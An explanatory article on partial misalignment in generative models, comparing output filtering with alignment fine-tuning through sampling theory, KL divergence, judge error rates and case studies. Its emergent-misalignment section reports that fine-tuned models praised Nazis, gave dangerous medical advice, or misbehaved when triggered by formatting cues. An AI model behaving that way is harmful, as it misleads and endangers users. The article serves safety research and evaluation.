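# Partial misalignment in generative models: filtering outputs compared with alignment fine-tuning

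## How generative models produce outputs and how they are corrected

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Examples include image generators such as Stable Diffusion and the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first pre-train the model by fitting a neural network to a very large collection of data, much of it from the web. Pre-training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights then stay the same unless someone trains the model further.

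A generative model is partially misaligned if it can give both good and bad outputs to the same request, though most may be good. Its operator can correct this in two broad ways. Alignment fine-tuning trains the model further, changing its weights so that it produces fewer bad outputs. Sampling-time correction leaves the weights unchanged and alters how the system draws or selects its outputs.

### Outputs as random draws

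Generative models often give different answers to the same prompt, by design. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, treats generation as sampling from a probability distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, likewise describe a language model as assigning a probability to every possible sequence of text. If p(x) is the probability that the model returns the output x for a given prompt, each answer is one random draw from p(x).

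The spread is useful, particularly for pictures. Thousands of valid images can satisfy the same prompt, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), so a model that always returned the same picture for "a church at dusk" would be a poor one even if the picture were good.

The example from here on is a small image model that generates pictures of churches, taken from *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (Yoon, Myoung and colleagues, 2023). About 11.4% of its pictures carry a stock-photo watermark, the lettering that picture agencies stamp across their previews. Presumably some of the training photographs had watermarks, and the model learned them as a feature of church pictures. In terms of p(x), the total probability is 0.114 for watermarked pictures and 0.886 for clean ones. Nobody can tell in advance which kind a given draw will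 produce. In a batch of twenty pictures, there is about a 91% chance that at least one has a watermark, although most will almost certainly be fine.

### Drawing text token by token

A language model does not draw a whole answer in one go. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and it produces them from left to right. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (everything developers do to a model after pre-training), gives the standard formula:

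p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Here x₁ is the first token, and the bar means "given". At each position the network scores every token in its vocabulary, and a simple calculation turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The sampler then picks a token and appends it to the text. The network scores the vocabulary again with the new token included in its input, so an unlucky pick affects everything after it.

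The sampler can always take the most probable token, which Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) call greedy decoding in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of text generation methods. But methods that search for the most probable text tend to produce bland, incoherent or repetitive writing, according to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). The sampler can instead draw each token at random with exactly the model's probabilities. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes that this gives unbiased samples from the model's distribution, but that the text often degenerates, apparently because the model's estimates are poor for very unlikely tokens. Longer answers are more likely to include such a token. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being one, a 500-token answer would contain at least one about 39% of the time.

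*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* introduced nucleus sampling, which cuts off the tail of the model's distribution over next tokens. The sampler keeps the most likely tokens that together hold the vast majority of the probability, and draws only from those. This corrects the sampling without changing the model's weights, so users of a language model that runs with nucleus sampling already receive outputs from a distribution slightly different from p(x).

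### Drawing images out of noise

Stable Diffusion and the church model are diffusion models, which learn to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, dates the method's rise to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). In that paper's training procedure, the computer mixes random noise into a clean image at one of 1,000 levels, from barely any to so much that nothing of the image survives. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and has to predict the noise that was added. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise.

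To generate an image, the sampler reverses this process, starting from pure noise and removing it over 1,000 steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image and the sampler removes a small part of it, then adds a little fresh noise at every step but the last. Both the starting noise and the added noise make the output random. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt, which steers each estimate towards images that fit it. To save computation, the church model removes noise from a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands to full size.

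Some newer image models use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. According to *Generative Models*, flow matching follows ordinary differential equations, while diffusion follows stochastic ones. Flow matching therefore adds no randomness along the way, so the starting noise determines the image. Both methods form the image over many small steps, and a correction can be applied at any of them.

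### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning trains a pre-trained model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form, the dataset consists of examples of the outputs the developer wants.

Lambert compares two language models to show the overall effect of post-training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pre-trained, named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, a gambling statute and a remark about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Supervised fine-tuning, one part of post-training, supplies the question-and-answer form. The network still learns to predict the next token, but it trains on different data and in smaller steps. For the language model OLMo 2, the developers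 set the peak step size thirty times lower in fine-tuning than in pre-training.

Image models now go through much the same stages. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on a small set of images from the developers' best sources, followed by reinforcement learning. To prepare the fine-tuning set, large vision-language models removed images with visible defects or poorly matched captions, and people then checked the rest. *Visual Generation in the New Era* reports a consensus that data quality limits what supervised fine-tuning can achieve more than model size does.

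For the church model, supervised fine-tuning would mean further training on clean photographs. That should make watermarks rarer, but the training would include no examples marked as something to avoid.

### Judges and reinforcement learning from human feedback

A developer needs a judge to penalise or filter bad outputs. The judge is a classifier or reward model that is trained on labelled examples to score outputs as good or bad. It is usually a separate neural network, sometimes much smaller than the model whose outputs it scores.

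The labels can be yes-or-no answers. For the church pictures, a person marked each image as acceptable or not, and the judge learned to estimate the probability that a new picture would get a "yes". About three minutes of labelling was enough to train it, partly because Yoon and colleagues started from a network that could already classify images.

For chatbots, the usual labels are comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The judge learns to give each answer a score r such that the gap between scores predicts the choice. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead for A means a chance of about 73%. Lambert stresses that only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no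 prediction. The judge can therefore rank answers, but its scores don't include a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable, so anyone who wants to use it as a filter has to set one separately.

Labels don't have to come directly from people. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), which presents a family of image and video models, used a rule of thumb instead of human annotation to build the comparisons for training a judge. The judge was trained to answer "Yes" if the first of two images was better and "No" if it was worse.

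A judge only approximates what people want, however it gets its labels. Korbak and colleagues list some of the reasons. Human annotators agreed with one another only 68% of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summaries, and 72% of the time in Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 work on following instructions. A model can also learn during training to produce outputs that the judge mistakenly scores highly. Watermarks are easier to label, since two people will rarely disagree about whether a picture has one.

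Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the judge to work in training. In Lambert's account it has three steps:

1. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions.
2. They collect human preferences and train a reward model on them.
3. They let the language model generate answers, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

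Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on each token of a given example, while RLHF trains it on whole answers that it has produced itself. RLHF can therefore make answers that the judge rates poorly less likely. For the church model, this would mean generating pictures, scoring them for watermarks, and changing the weights so that the model produces watermarked pictures less often.

The third step can reduce the variety of a model's outputs. Korbak and colleagues show that if only the reward counts, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. A watermark judge doesn't score variety, so a model that produced one clean church over and over would score as well as one that produced thousands of different clean churches. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which requires a measure of distance between distributions.

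### KL divergence

The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P puts more probability on things that Q considers unlikely.

Take the church model and look only at whether a picture has a watermark. The original model Q gives 0.886 to clean pictures and 0.114 to watermarked ones. Suppose that fine-tuning produces a model P with 0.99 and 0.01. Then

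KL(P‖Q) = 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.886) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.114) ≈ 0.110 − 0.024 = 0.086 nats.

If P never produced a watermark, the divergence would be ln(1 / 0.886), or about 0.12 nats. If half of the original pictures had been watermarked, removing them all would have taken 0.69 nats. The minimum divergence needed to remove a fault is therefore small when the fault is rare and grows as it becomes more common.

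The order of the two distributions matters. KL(Q‖P) is infinite when P never produces a watermark, because the original model Q still gives watermarked pictures some probability. RLHF normally uses KL(P‖Q), as in the example, with the fine-tuned model first.

The example also ignores everything in the picture except the watermark. If fine-tuning had also made the model stop drawing brick churches, the two-outcome figure would still be 0.086 nats, but the divergence over complete pictures would be higher. The figure is therefore a lower bound on the divergence over complete pictures.

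### Where a correction can enter

Someone who wants to get rid of the watermarks can intervene at four points between collecting the data and delivering a picture.

The earliest place to correct a model is its training data. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages of filtering for an image model's training set. The filters remove, among other things, low-resolution images, near-duplicates, rotated pictures and captions that do not match their image, including machine-generated apologies for failing to write a caption. For the church model, this would mean discarding every watermarked photograph and retraining from the beginning. Only someone with the data and the budget for a full training run can do this, and it suits faults that people anticipated. Yoon and colleagues point out that operators may set a standard after training, for instance by deciding that a finished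 model should no longer generate human faces.

Next come the weights. The operator keeps the pre-trained model and trains it further, on clean photographs or against a watermark judge.

The third point at which outputs can be corrected is during sampling. Nucleus sampling works at this point, as does guidance, which uses the judge to steer an output while the model is still generating it. In the church model, guidance would steer the denoising steps away from a watermark before the picture was complete.

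Filtering is the last point of correction and acts on the finished output. The system generates a complete picture, the judge scores it, and the system withholds the picture if it fails. Korbak and colleagues describe the simplest procedure for text, which is to discard an unacceptable sample and draw another. A variant, best-of-N, draws several outputs and returns the one with the highest score.

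Guidance, filtering and best-of-N are all sampling-time corrections, but they require different degrees of access to the model. Welleck and colleagues explain that methods that act on each token generally need the model's scores or next-token probabilities. Methods that work on whole outputs can treat the model as a black box and call it again. A customer who can use a model only through a company's interface can therefore filter its outputs, but may not be able to steer them during generation.

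Fine-tuning the church model to a 1% watermark rate would produce a second set of weights and a new p(x). The new model would reach that rate without a judge, but the churches themselves might also change somewhat. With a filter, the model keeps its old weights and still produces watermarks in 11.4% of draws. A perfect judge would discard about 114 of every 1,000 pictures and pass the rest unchanged.

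## What partial misalignment is

### The origin of the term

The term "partial misalignment" comes from Yoon and colleagues, who applied it to diffusion models. They called the removal of bad images "censoring" and noted that it does not aim to improve the good ones. For example, if only images with watermarks count as bad, a picture of a church with a crooked spire and no watermark counts as good, so censoring does not correct the spire.

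In their formalism, r(x) is the probability that the output x is benign, meaning free of the unwanted feature. (It always lies between 0 and 1, unlike the open-ended scores of a chatbot's reward model.) It is close to 1 for an obviously clean church and close to 0 for one with lettering across it. Pictures that people would disagree about fall in between. The goal is to draw from the filtered distribution, which is the model's own distribution reweighted by r(x):

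p(x) r(x) / Σ p(x′) r(x′)

The sum runs over all possible outputs x′. It equals the chance that a single draw is good, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

If r is 1 for every clean church and 0 for every watermarked one, the sum is 0.886, so each clean picture becomes 1 / 0.886, or about 1.13, times as likely as before. If the model drew a certain clean brick church twice as often as a certain clean wooden one, it still does. A picture with a faint smudge that half of all viewers would take for a watermark has an r of 0.5, so it loses half its weight relative to the clean pictures.

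Yoon and colleagues distinguish goals that people set before training from goals they adopt afterwards. A text-to-image model that produces nudity when the prompt does not ask for it violates a goal its developers presumably had all along. If an operator bans human faces only after training, the model becomes misaligned when the rule changes, even though its weights stay the same. Misalignment in this sense depends on both the model and the standard, so a bad rate is meaningful only once someone states the standard. For example, the church model's bad rate is 11.4% for a customer who objects to watermarks and zero for one who doesn't.

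### A definition for a single prompt

The bad rate q is the probability that one sampled output is bad, given a model, sampling method, prompt and standard. The model is partially misaligned on that prompt if q is strictly between 0 and 1 and good outputs are not vanishingly rare. The church model takes no prompt, so it has a single q of 0.114.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study the same quantity for language models, with harmfulness as the standard. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully with greedy decoding, but 74.0% harmfully at least once in the 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

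Some of these cases may be false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in every 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would have at least one flagged answer after 10,000 draws. The judge seems to err less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, since Olmo-3-7B's figure was 17.9%. Even so, by the definition above, safety-trained models are probably partially misaligned on many requests, often with a very small q. A small q still matters at scale. Angell and colleagues point out that a service handling a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will give one such answer a day on average.

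The definition requires that good outputs not be vanishingly rare because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. Without this condition, a program that typed letters and spaces at random would be partially misaligned, since it would produce any given 20-character sentence about once in 4 × 10²⁸ attempts. "Vanishingly rare" has no sharp threshold and depends on how many draws someone can make. When q is 0.9, getting one good output takes ten draws on average, and when q is 0.9999, it takes ten thousand.

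### Incapacity, total failure and misuse

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which presented the code-writing model Codex, calls a system misaligned if it is "capable" of a task but "chooses" not to do it (quotation marks in the original). A system that lacks the ability is "just incompetent". In the paper's example, a user's code contains subtle mistakes, and Codex may continue it with code that looks right but is wrong, even though it can write better code.

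Good draws are evidence of ability, so partial misalignment usually differs from incapacity. A model could not plausibly produce a working 300-line program by luck. Short answers are an exception because a model can get them right by guessing. A model with no knowledge of a subject can answer a yes-or-no question at random and be right half the time, giving it a q of 0.5. A judge with the correct answer could still pick out the correct draws, but the knowledge would come from the judge.

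When q is 1, the model is misaligned on every output. If every training photograph had carried a watermark, the church model would probably put one on every picture. The sum in the formula would then be zero, and there would be no filtered distribution to draw from.

Misuse is a different problem, because the output may have nothing wrong with it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of a phishing email, which may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, as ordinary work emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a judge that scores the email would be correct to pass it.

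Some harmful requests state their purpose. One of the 313 requests that Angell and colleagues used asks how to write a deceptive email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. An operator can count any helpful answer to that request as bad. A model that sometimes refuses and sometimes helps is then partially misaligned on it. The difference from requests that don't state their purpose is that the prompt and the output together contain enough information to tell a good output from a bad one.

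### A model that is bad on most draws

A model can be partially misaligned even if most of its outputs are bad. Yoon and colleagues tested an image model on the category "tench", a freshwater fish. Most of the training photographs for this category show an angler holding up the catch, with the angler's face clearly visible. The model learned to generate faces along with the fish, and 68.6% of its tench images contained one. Yoon and colleagues wanted tench images without human faces, partly because a generated face may reproduce that of a real person, whom a reverse image search could identify.

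Almost a third of this model's pictures are what the operator wants, so it is partially misaligned, like the church model. Yoon and colleagues treat it as another case for censoring. In their other four tests, the share of bad outputs before correction ranged from 11.4% to 23.7%.

### Averages over many prompts

Very different models can have the same average bad rate over a set of prompts. Suppose one model fails on 1% of draws for each of 100 prompts. Every user occasionally gets a bad answer, and another draw will almost always fix it. A second model always fails on one of the 100 prompts and never on the other 99. Its average is also 1%, but a user who sends the failing prompt will never get a good answer, however many times they draw. Judged prompt by prompt, the second model is totally misaligned on one prompt and fully aligned on the rest, so it is not partially misaligned on any of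 them.

Real models seem to lie between these extremes. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, sampling 5 answers per prompt in one run and 150 in another. The average unsafe rate barely differed, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

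Nearly three quarters of the prompts produced no unsafe answer in 150 draws. The unsafe answers all came from the other 27%, where on average about 28% of answers were unsafe. If every prompt had instead had a 7.5% chance of an unsafe answer on each draw, about 1,840 prompts would have produced at least one in five draws, and practically all of them would have in 150.

The exact count of failing prompts is less reliable than the pattern. One of the researchers scored 200 answers by hand, and the automatic judge agreed on 80% of them. Each prompt is sampled 150 times, so a safe prompt counts as failing if the judge wrongly flags even one answer.

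A few draws without a failure are weak evidence that a prompt will not fail. A prompt with a q of 1% passes five draws without a failure 95% of the time, and 150 draws 22% of the time. However, failures tend to cluster by subject. Broadwater and Broadwater took the prompts that had not failed in the five-draw run and ranked them with a model trained on the prompts' wording and meaning. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed, while a random tenth would have contained 10%.

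### Faults in the proportions

Some faults are visible only across many outputs. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) prompted six image models for portraits of people in five hospital jobs, with five wordings for each job and 100 images per wording. All six models drew every nurse as a woman. HunyuanImage 2.1, HiDream-I1-dev and Qwen-Image drew every surgeon as a man, while the share of surgeons drawn as men was 97% for Stable Diffusion XL, 92% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 23% for FLUX.1-dev.

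When a model draws too many surgeons as men, the fault is in the distribution p(x), since each portrait is acceptable on its own. A judge that looked at one image at a time would give each portrait an r near 1, so filtering would leave the distribution practically unchanged.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of constraint in an experiment on generated biographies. A pointwise constraint applies to each text, for example that every biography must be about a scientist. A distributional constraint, such as requiring half of the biographies to be about women, applies to the whole collection. Partial misalignment, as defined here, concerns violations of pointwise constraints.

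The surgeon example would fit the definition if a batch of portraits counted as a single output. Suppose the standard requires four to six women in every ten portraits. If each portrait from Stable Diffusion 3.5 has an independent 8% chance of showing a woman, about one batch in 170 passes, so the operator could find passing batches by generating batches repeatedly. The three models that drew only men may never produce one.

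Someone also has to choose the target proportion of women, which could be half or women's actual share of surgeons. The proportion a model produces also depends on the prompt's wording. Men made up 5% of the surgeons FLUX generated when the prompt was for a "beautiful" portrait and 67% when it was for a "corporate" one.

### Whether filtering makes a model aligned

Suppose a company puts a perfect watermark filter behind the church model, so that customers receive only pictures without watermarks. People disagree about whether the model is now aligned. Some define alignment by the behaviour of the whole system, including its filters, and others by the tendencies of the model, which the filter leaves unchanged.

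Safety engineering has a similar division. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers working on the safety of the most advanced AI models usually consider the model apart from any particular application, for example whether it could evade human control.

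Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model's safety depends largely on where and how it is deployed, and that people can rarely settle safety questions by looking at the model alone. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to faults such as bias and accidents. Its central premise, that the model lacks the context needed to spot the harm, does not hold for watermarks, which are visible in the image. The argument therefore only weakly supports the view that a filter makes a model aligned. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. This position concerns where to intervene and is compatible with either definition of alignment.

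The church model is still misaligned under the Codex paper's definition, however, even with the filter in place, because it can draw churches without watermarks but sometimes draws them with watermarks.

For watermarks, the two sides agree on all the facts. The model has a bad rate of 11.4% and the company's service has a bad rate of zero, so people only need to say which one they mean. The disagreement is more substantive if a model's tendencies can predict bad outputs that nobody has seen yet. Most of the evidence on whether they can comes from research on emergent misalignment.

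### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives Betley and colleagues' rates for such misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a larger set of 48. When Betley and colleagues kept the same code but changed the training examples so that the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

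The resulting model is partially misaligned by the definition above. But OpenAI had given GPT-4o safety training before Betley and colleagues introduced the fault by fine-tuning. Their result therefore does not show that faults left over from pre-training, such as the church model's watermarks, have similar causes.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of the misalignment inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers when the researchers strengthened this feature, and the fine-tuned models became less misaligned when they weakened it.

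Some researchers suggest that a model may learn patterns for many kinds of character in pre-training, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious patterns because they make bad advice more likely, and this also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data. When 5% of the examples were bad, the feature was clearly more active, but the model still scored 0% for misalignment on their test. Misaligned answers appeared at larger shares. This supports the view that a model can have a misaligned tendency before any test of its outputs reveals it.

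Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the narrow fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same text twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. Part of the difference was the same across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked this shared part during fine-tuning on bad data, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. When he added the shared part to the model without any fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers rose as high as 45.4%. All the results come from one model that had already been instruction-tuned, so they do not show whether the structure dates from pre-training.

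Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared the scores of pre-trained and narrowly fine-tuned models question by question. On their two larger question sets, the average correlation was about 0.30. This is consistent with some influence from pre-training, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 9% of the variation between questions.

Other research finds similar internal changes in several models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates from 16.67% to 35% across models and subjects. Features linked to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger in every model, but most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that such similarities do not show whether the same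 components cause the behaviour in each model.

There are also more basic doubts about the account in terms of characters, which is plausible but unsettled. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that existing explanations rely too narrowly on manipulating internal representations that researchers define subjectively. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the data. It also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

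Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, provide evidence from model outputs alone. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding data. With this instruction, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

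Further training on good examples reduced this effect but did not remove it. A model trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation had a near-zero rate of misaligned answers on the standard questions. The rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, with the formatting instruction, while GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning stayed at 0%.

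Someone who defines alignment by the behaviour of the whole system can accept these findings, because a filter that recognises misaligned answers would block them with or without the formatting instruction. But a low rate of misaligned answers on one set of prompts is weak evidence about prompts that look different, so it is not a good reason to leave the filter out.

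## Selecting among finished outputs

Filtering needs only finished outputs and a judge, so an operator can use it with any model that they can sample more than once.

### Rejection sampling

The basic procedure is rejection sampling. For the church model it goes as follows:

1. The model generates a complete picture.
2. The judge estimates r(x), the probability that the picture has no watermark.
3. The system uses this score to accept or reject the picture.
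4. After an acceptance, the customer receives the picture. After a rejection, the system discards it and goes back to step 1.

In step 3, the system can accept each picture x with probability r(x), so a picture with an r of 0.5 passes half the time. This produces exactly the filtered distribution. In any round, the model draws x and the system accepts it with probability p(x)r(x). The probability that the system accepts some picture in that round is the sum of p(x′)r(x′) over all pictures x′. These probabilities are the same in every round, so the picture that eventually comes out is x with probability p(x)r(x) divided by that sum.

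The system can also accept every picture that scores above a threshold, such as 0.8, and reject the rest. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of yes-or-no rule for text. It shows that redrawing until an output passes reproduces the model's own distribution over the outputs that satisfy the rule.

Random acceptance and a threshold treat doubtful cases differently. Suppose 80% of pictures are plainly clean, 10% plainly have a watermark, and 10% have a smudge that half of all viewers would take for a watermark. Random acceptance passes half of the smudged pictures, which then make up 5.9% of what customers receive. A threshold of 0.8 removes them all, and a threshold of 0.3 keeps them all, which raises their share to 11.1%. The operator can thus use the threshold to set how strict the filter is. A threshold also always accepts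 or always rejects a given picture, whereas random acceptance passes a picture with an r of 0.01 1% of the time. This difference matters little for watermarks but more for outputs that could do serious harm.

### How much a filter removes

Real judges make mistakes in both directions. The miss rate m is the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate f is the share of good outputs that it rejects. A draw passes the filter if it is bad and the judge misses it, which has probability qm, or if it is good and the judge accepts it, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − f). The acceptance rate is the sum:

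A = qm + (1 − q)(1 − f)

The share of accepted outputs that are bad is qm / A. Drawing until the judge accepts an output takes 1 / A draws on average.

If a judge misses 5% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, the results depend on how often the model produces bad outputs. When 10% of the model's outputs are bad, the acceptance rate is A = 0.005 + 0.81 = 0.815. About 0.6% of accepted outputs are then bad, and it takes 1.2 draws on average to get an accepted output. When 90% are bad, A = 0.045 + 0.09 = 0.135, so 33% of accepted outputs are bad and it takes an average of 7.4 draws to get one.

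The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the results differ because the odds of a bad output before filtering differ. Filtering multiplies those odds by m / (1 − f), which is 1/18 for this judge. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 162, while odds of 9 to 1 fall only to 1 to 2.

More draws do not solve this problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a system ends up with a good output if it draws N times and returns a random one of the outputs that the judge accepts. In the notation used here, it is

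[(1 − q)(1 − f) / A] × [1 − (1 − A)^N]

The first bracket is the share of accepted outputs that are good, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one output, which approaches 1 as N grows. With a 90% bad rate, ten draws give a 51% chance of a good output. Fifty draws give almost 67%, and more draws cannot raise the chance above 67%.

The formulas apply to one prompt at a time, so using an average bad rate can give a misleading answer. Suppose half of a service's prompts have a bad rate of 10% and half have a bad rate of 90%. Applying the formula to the average of 50% gives a bad rate of 5.3% among delivered outputs. The true rate is 17%, because the system keeps redrawing on each difficult prompt until something passes. In a similar example from Iyengar, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a set of maths problems 27% of the time on average.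 If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict may not help, because an output that fools a judge once will often fool it again. Suppose 10% of bad outputs each fool the judge on 70% of calls, the other bad outputs never fool it, and it accepts good outputs on 90% of calls. Taking the majority of three calls lowers the false rejection rate from 10% to 2.8% but raises the miss rate from 7% to 7.8%. The ratio m / (1 − f) rises slightly, so a larger share of the accepted outputs is bad. Iyengar found this effect with real judges on one set of maths problems but not on a set of science questions. Using different judges helps only partly, since a third of the wrong answers in the maths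 set fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

### What to do after a rejection

In the setup described so far, the system draws another output after every rejection. It can instead refuse the request or pass it to another model.

All three options are tolerable for the church model, which has a bad rate of 11.4%. With the same judge, A is 0.803. If the system draws again, 0.71% of the pictures it delivers have a watermark. If it refuses, 0.57% of requests produce a watermarked picture and 19.7% produce nothing, and nearly half of the withheld pictures were clean. If it falls back on a second, unfiltered model with a 1% bad rate, 0.77% of requests produce a watermarked picture.

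Refusing and redrawing differ far more on a prompt where nearly every output is bad. If 99% of outputs are bad and the judge stops 95% of them, a system that refuses after a rejection delivers a bad output on about 5% of requests. A system that redraws after each rejection gives the judge another chance to make a mistake, and 85% of the outputs it delivers are bad. Redrawing is therefore a poor response to a request for dangerous instructions, even with a judge that works well on ordinary prompts. However, refusing protects only against a single attempt, because a user who repeats the request is in effect drawing again.

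Redrawing also needs a limit, because a prompt with no acceptable outputs would otherwise keep the system running forever. The operator must decide what the system does when it reaches that limit. One algorithm in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) returns one further draw without checking it. This hardly affects average quality if the limit is high, but a safety filter should not deliver an output that no judge has accepted.

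### How far a filter moves the distribution

A perfect filter makes every good output 1 / (1 − q) times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the original model is

KL(g‖p) = −ln(1 − q)

where g is the filtered distribution. This comes to 0.11 nats for a bad rate of 10% and 2.30 for a bad rate of 90%.

No distribution that excludes all bad outputs can be closer to the original. Let P be any distribution over good outputs only. Since p(x) = (1 − q) g(x) for every good output,

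KL(P‖p) = KL(P‖g) − ln(1 − q)

KL(P‖g) is zero when P and g are the same and positive otherwise, so Kim and colleagues define g as the ideal result of any method that must satisfy a strict rule.

An imperfect judge with a threshold moves the distribution by −ln A. In the example with a bad rate of 10%, this is 0.20 nats, nearly twice the minimum, because the judge also discards a tenth of the good outputs. The practical effect depends on which good outputs it discards. Customers won't notice the loss of a random tenth of the clean church pictures, but if the judge mistakes the painted letters on noticeboards for watermarks and rejects the churches that have them, noticeboards will disappear from the pictures.

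A large divergence also means many draws, since the average number is 1 / A. When very few outputs pass, Kim and colleagues first fine-tune the model to satisfy the rule more often and then filter its outputs. This reduces the number of draws, but the results no longer exactly follow the distribution obtained by filtering the original model.

### Redwood Research's story filter

Redwood Research tested how reliable a filter could be if its operators treated every failure as a catastrophe (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A small language model received three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. A continuation counted as a failure if it introduced a physical injury to any character. The filter used a separate network with 304 million parameters, which Redwood trained on passages that contractors had labelled.

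On a test set of about 100,000 passages, 2,447 of the continuations (2.4%) were injurious. The first version of the judge missed 2 of them and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. If all prompts were alike, the formula would give one injurious continuation in about 36,000 delivered, compared with one in 41 without the filter. With only two misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

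Redwood reached this miss rate with a strict threshold, rejecting any continuation that the judge scored as more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious. To check whether this reduced quality, contractors compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones. Across four versions of the judge, they preferred the filtered continuation 49.2% to 49.6% of the time. Using no filter would give 50%, so the filter barely affected quality.

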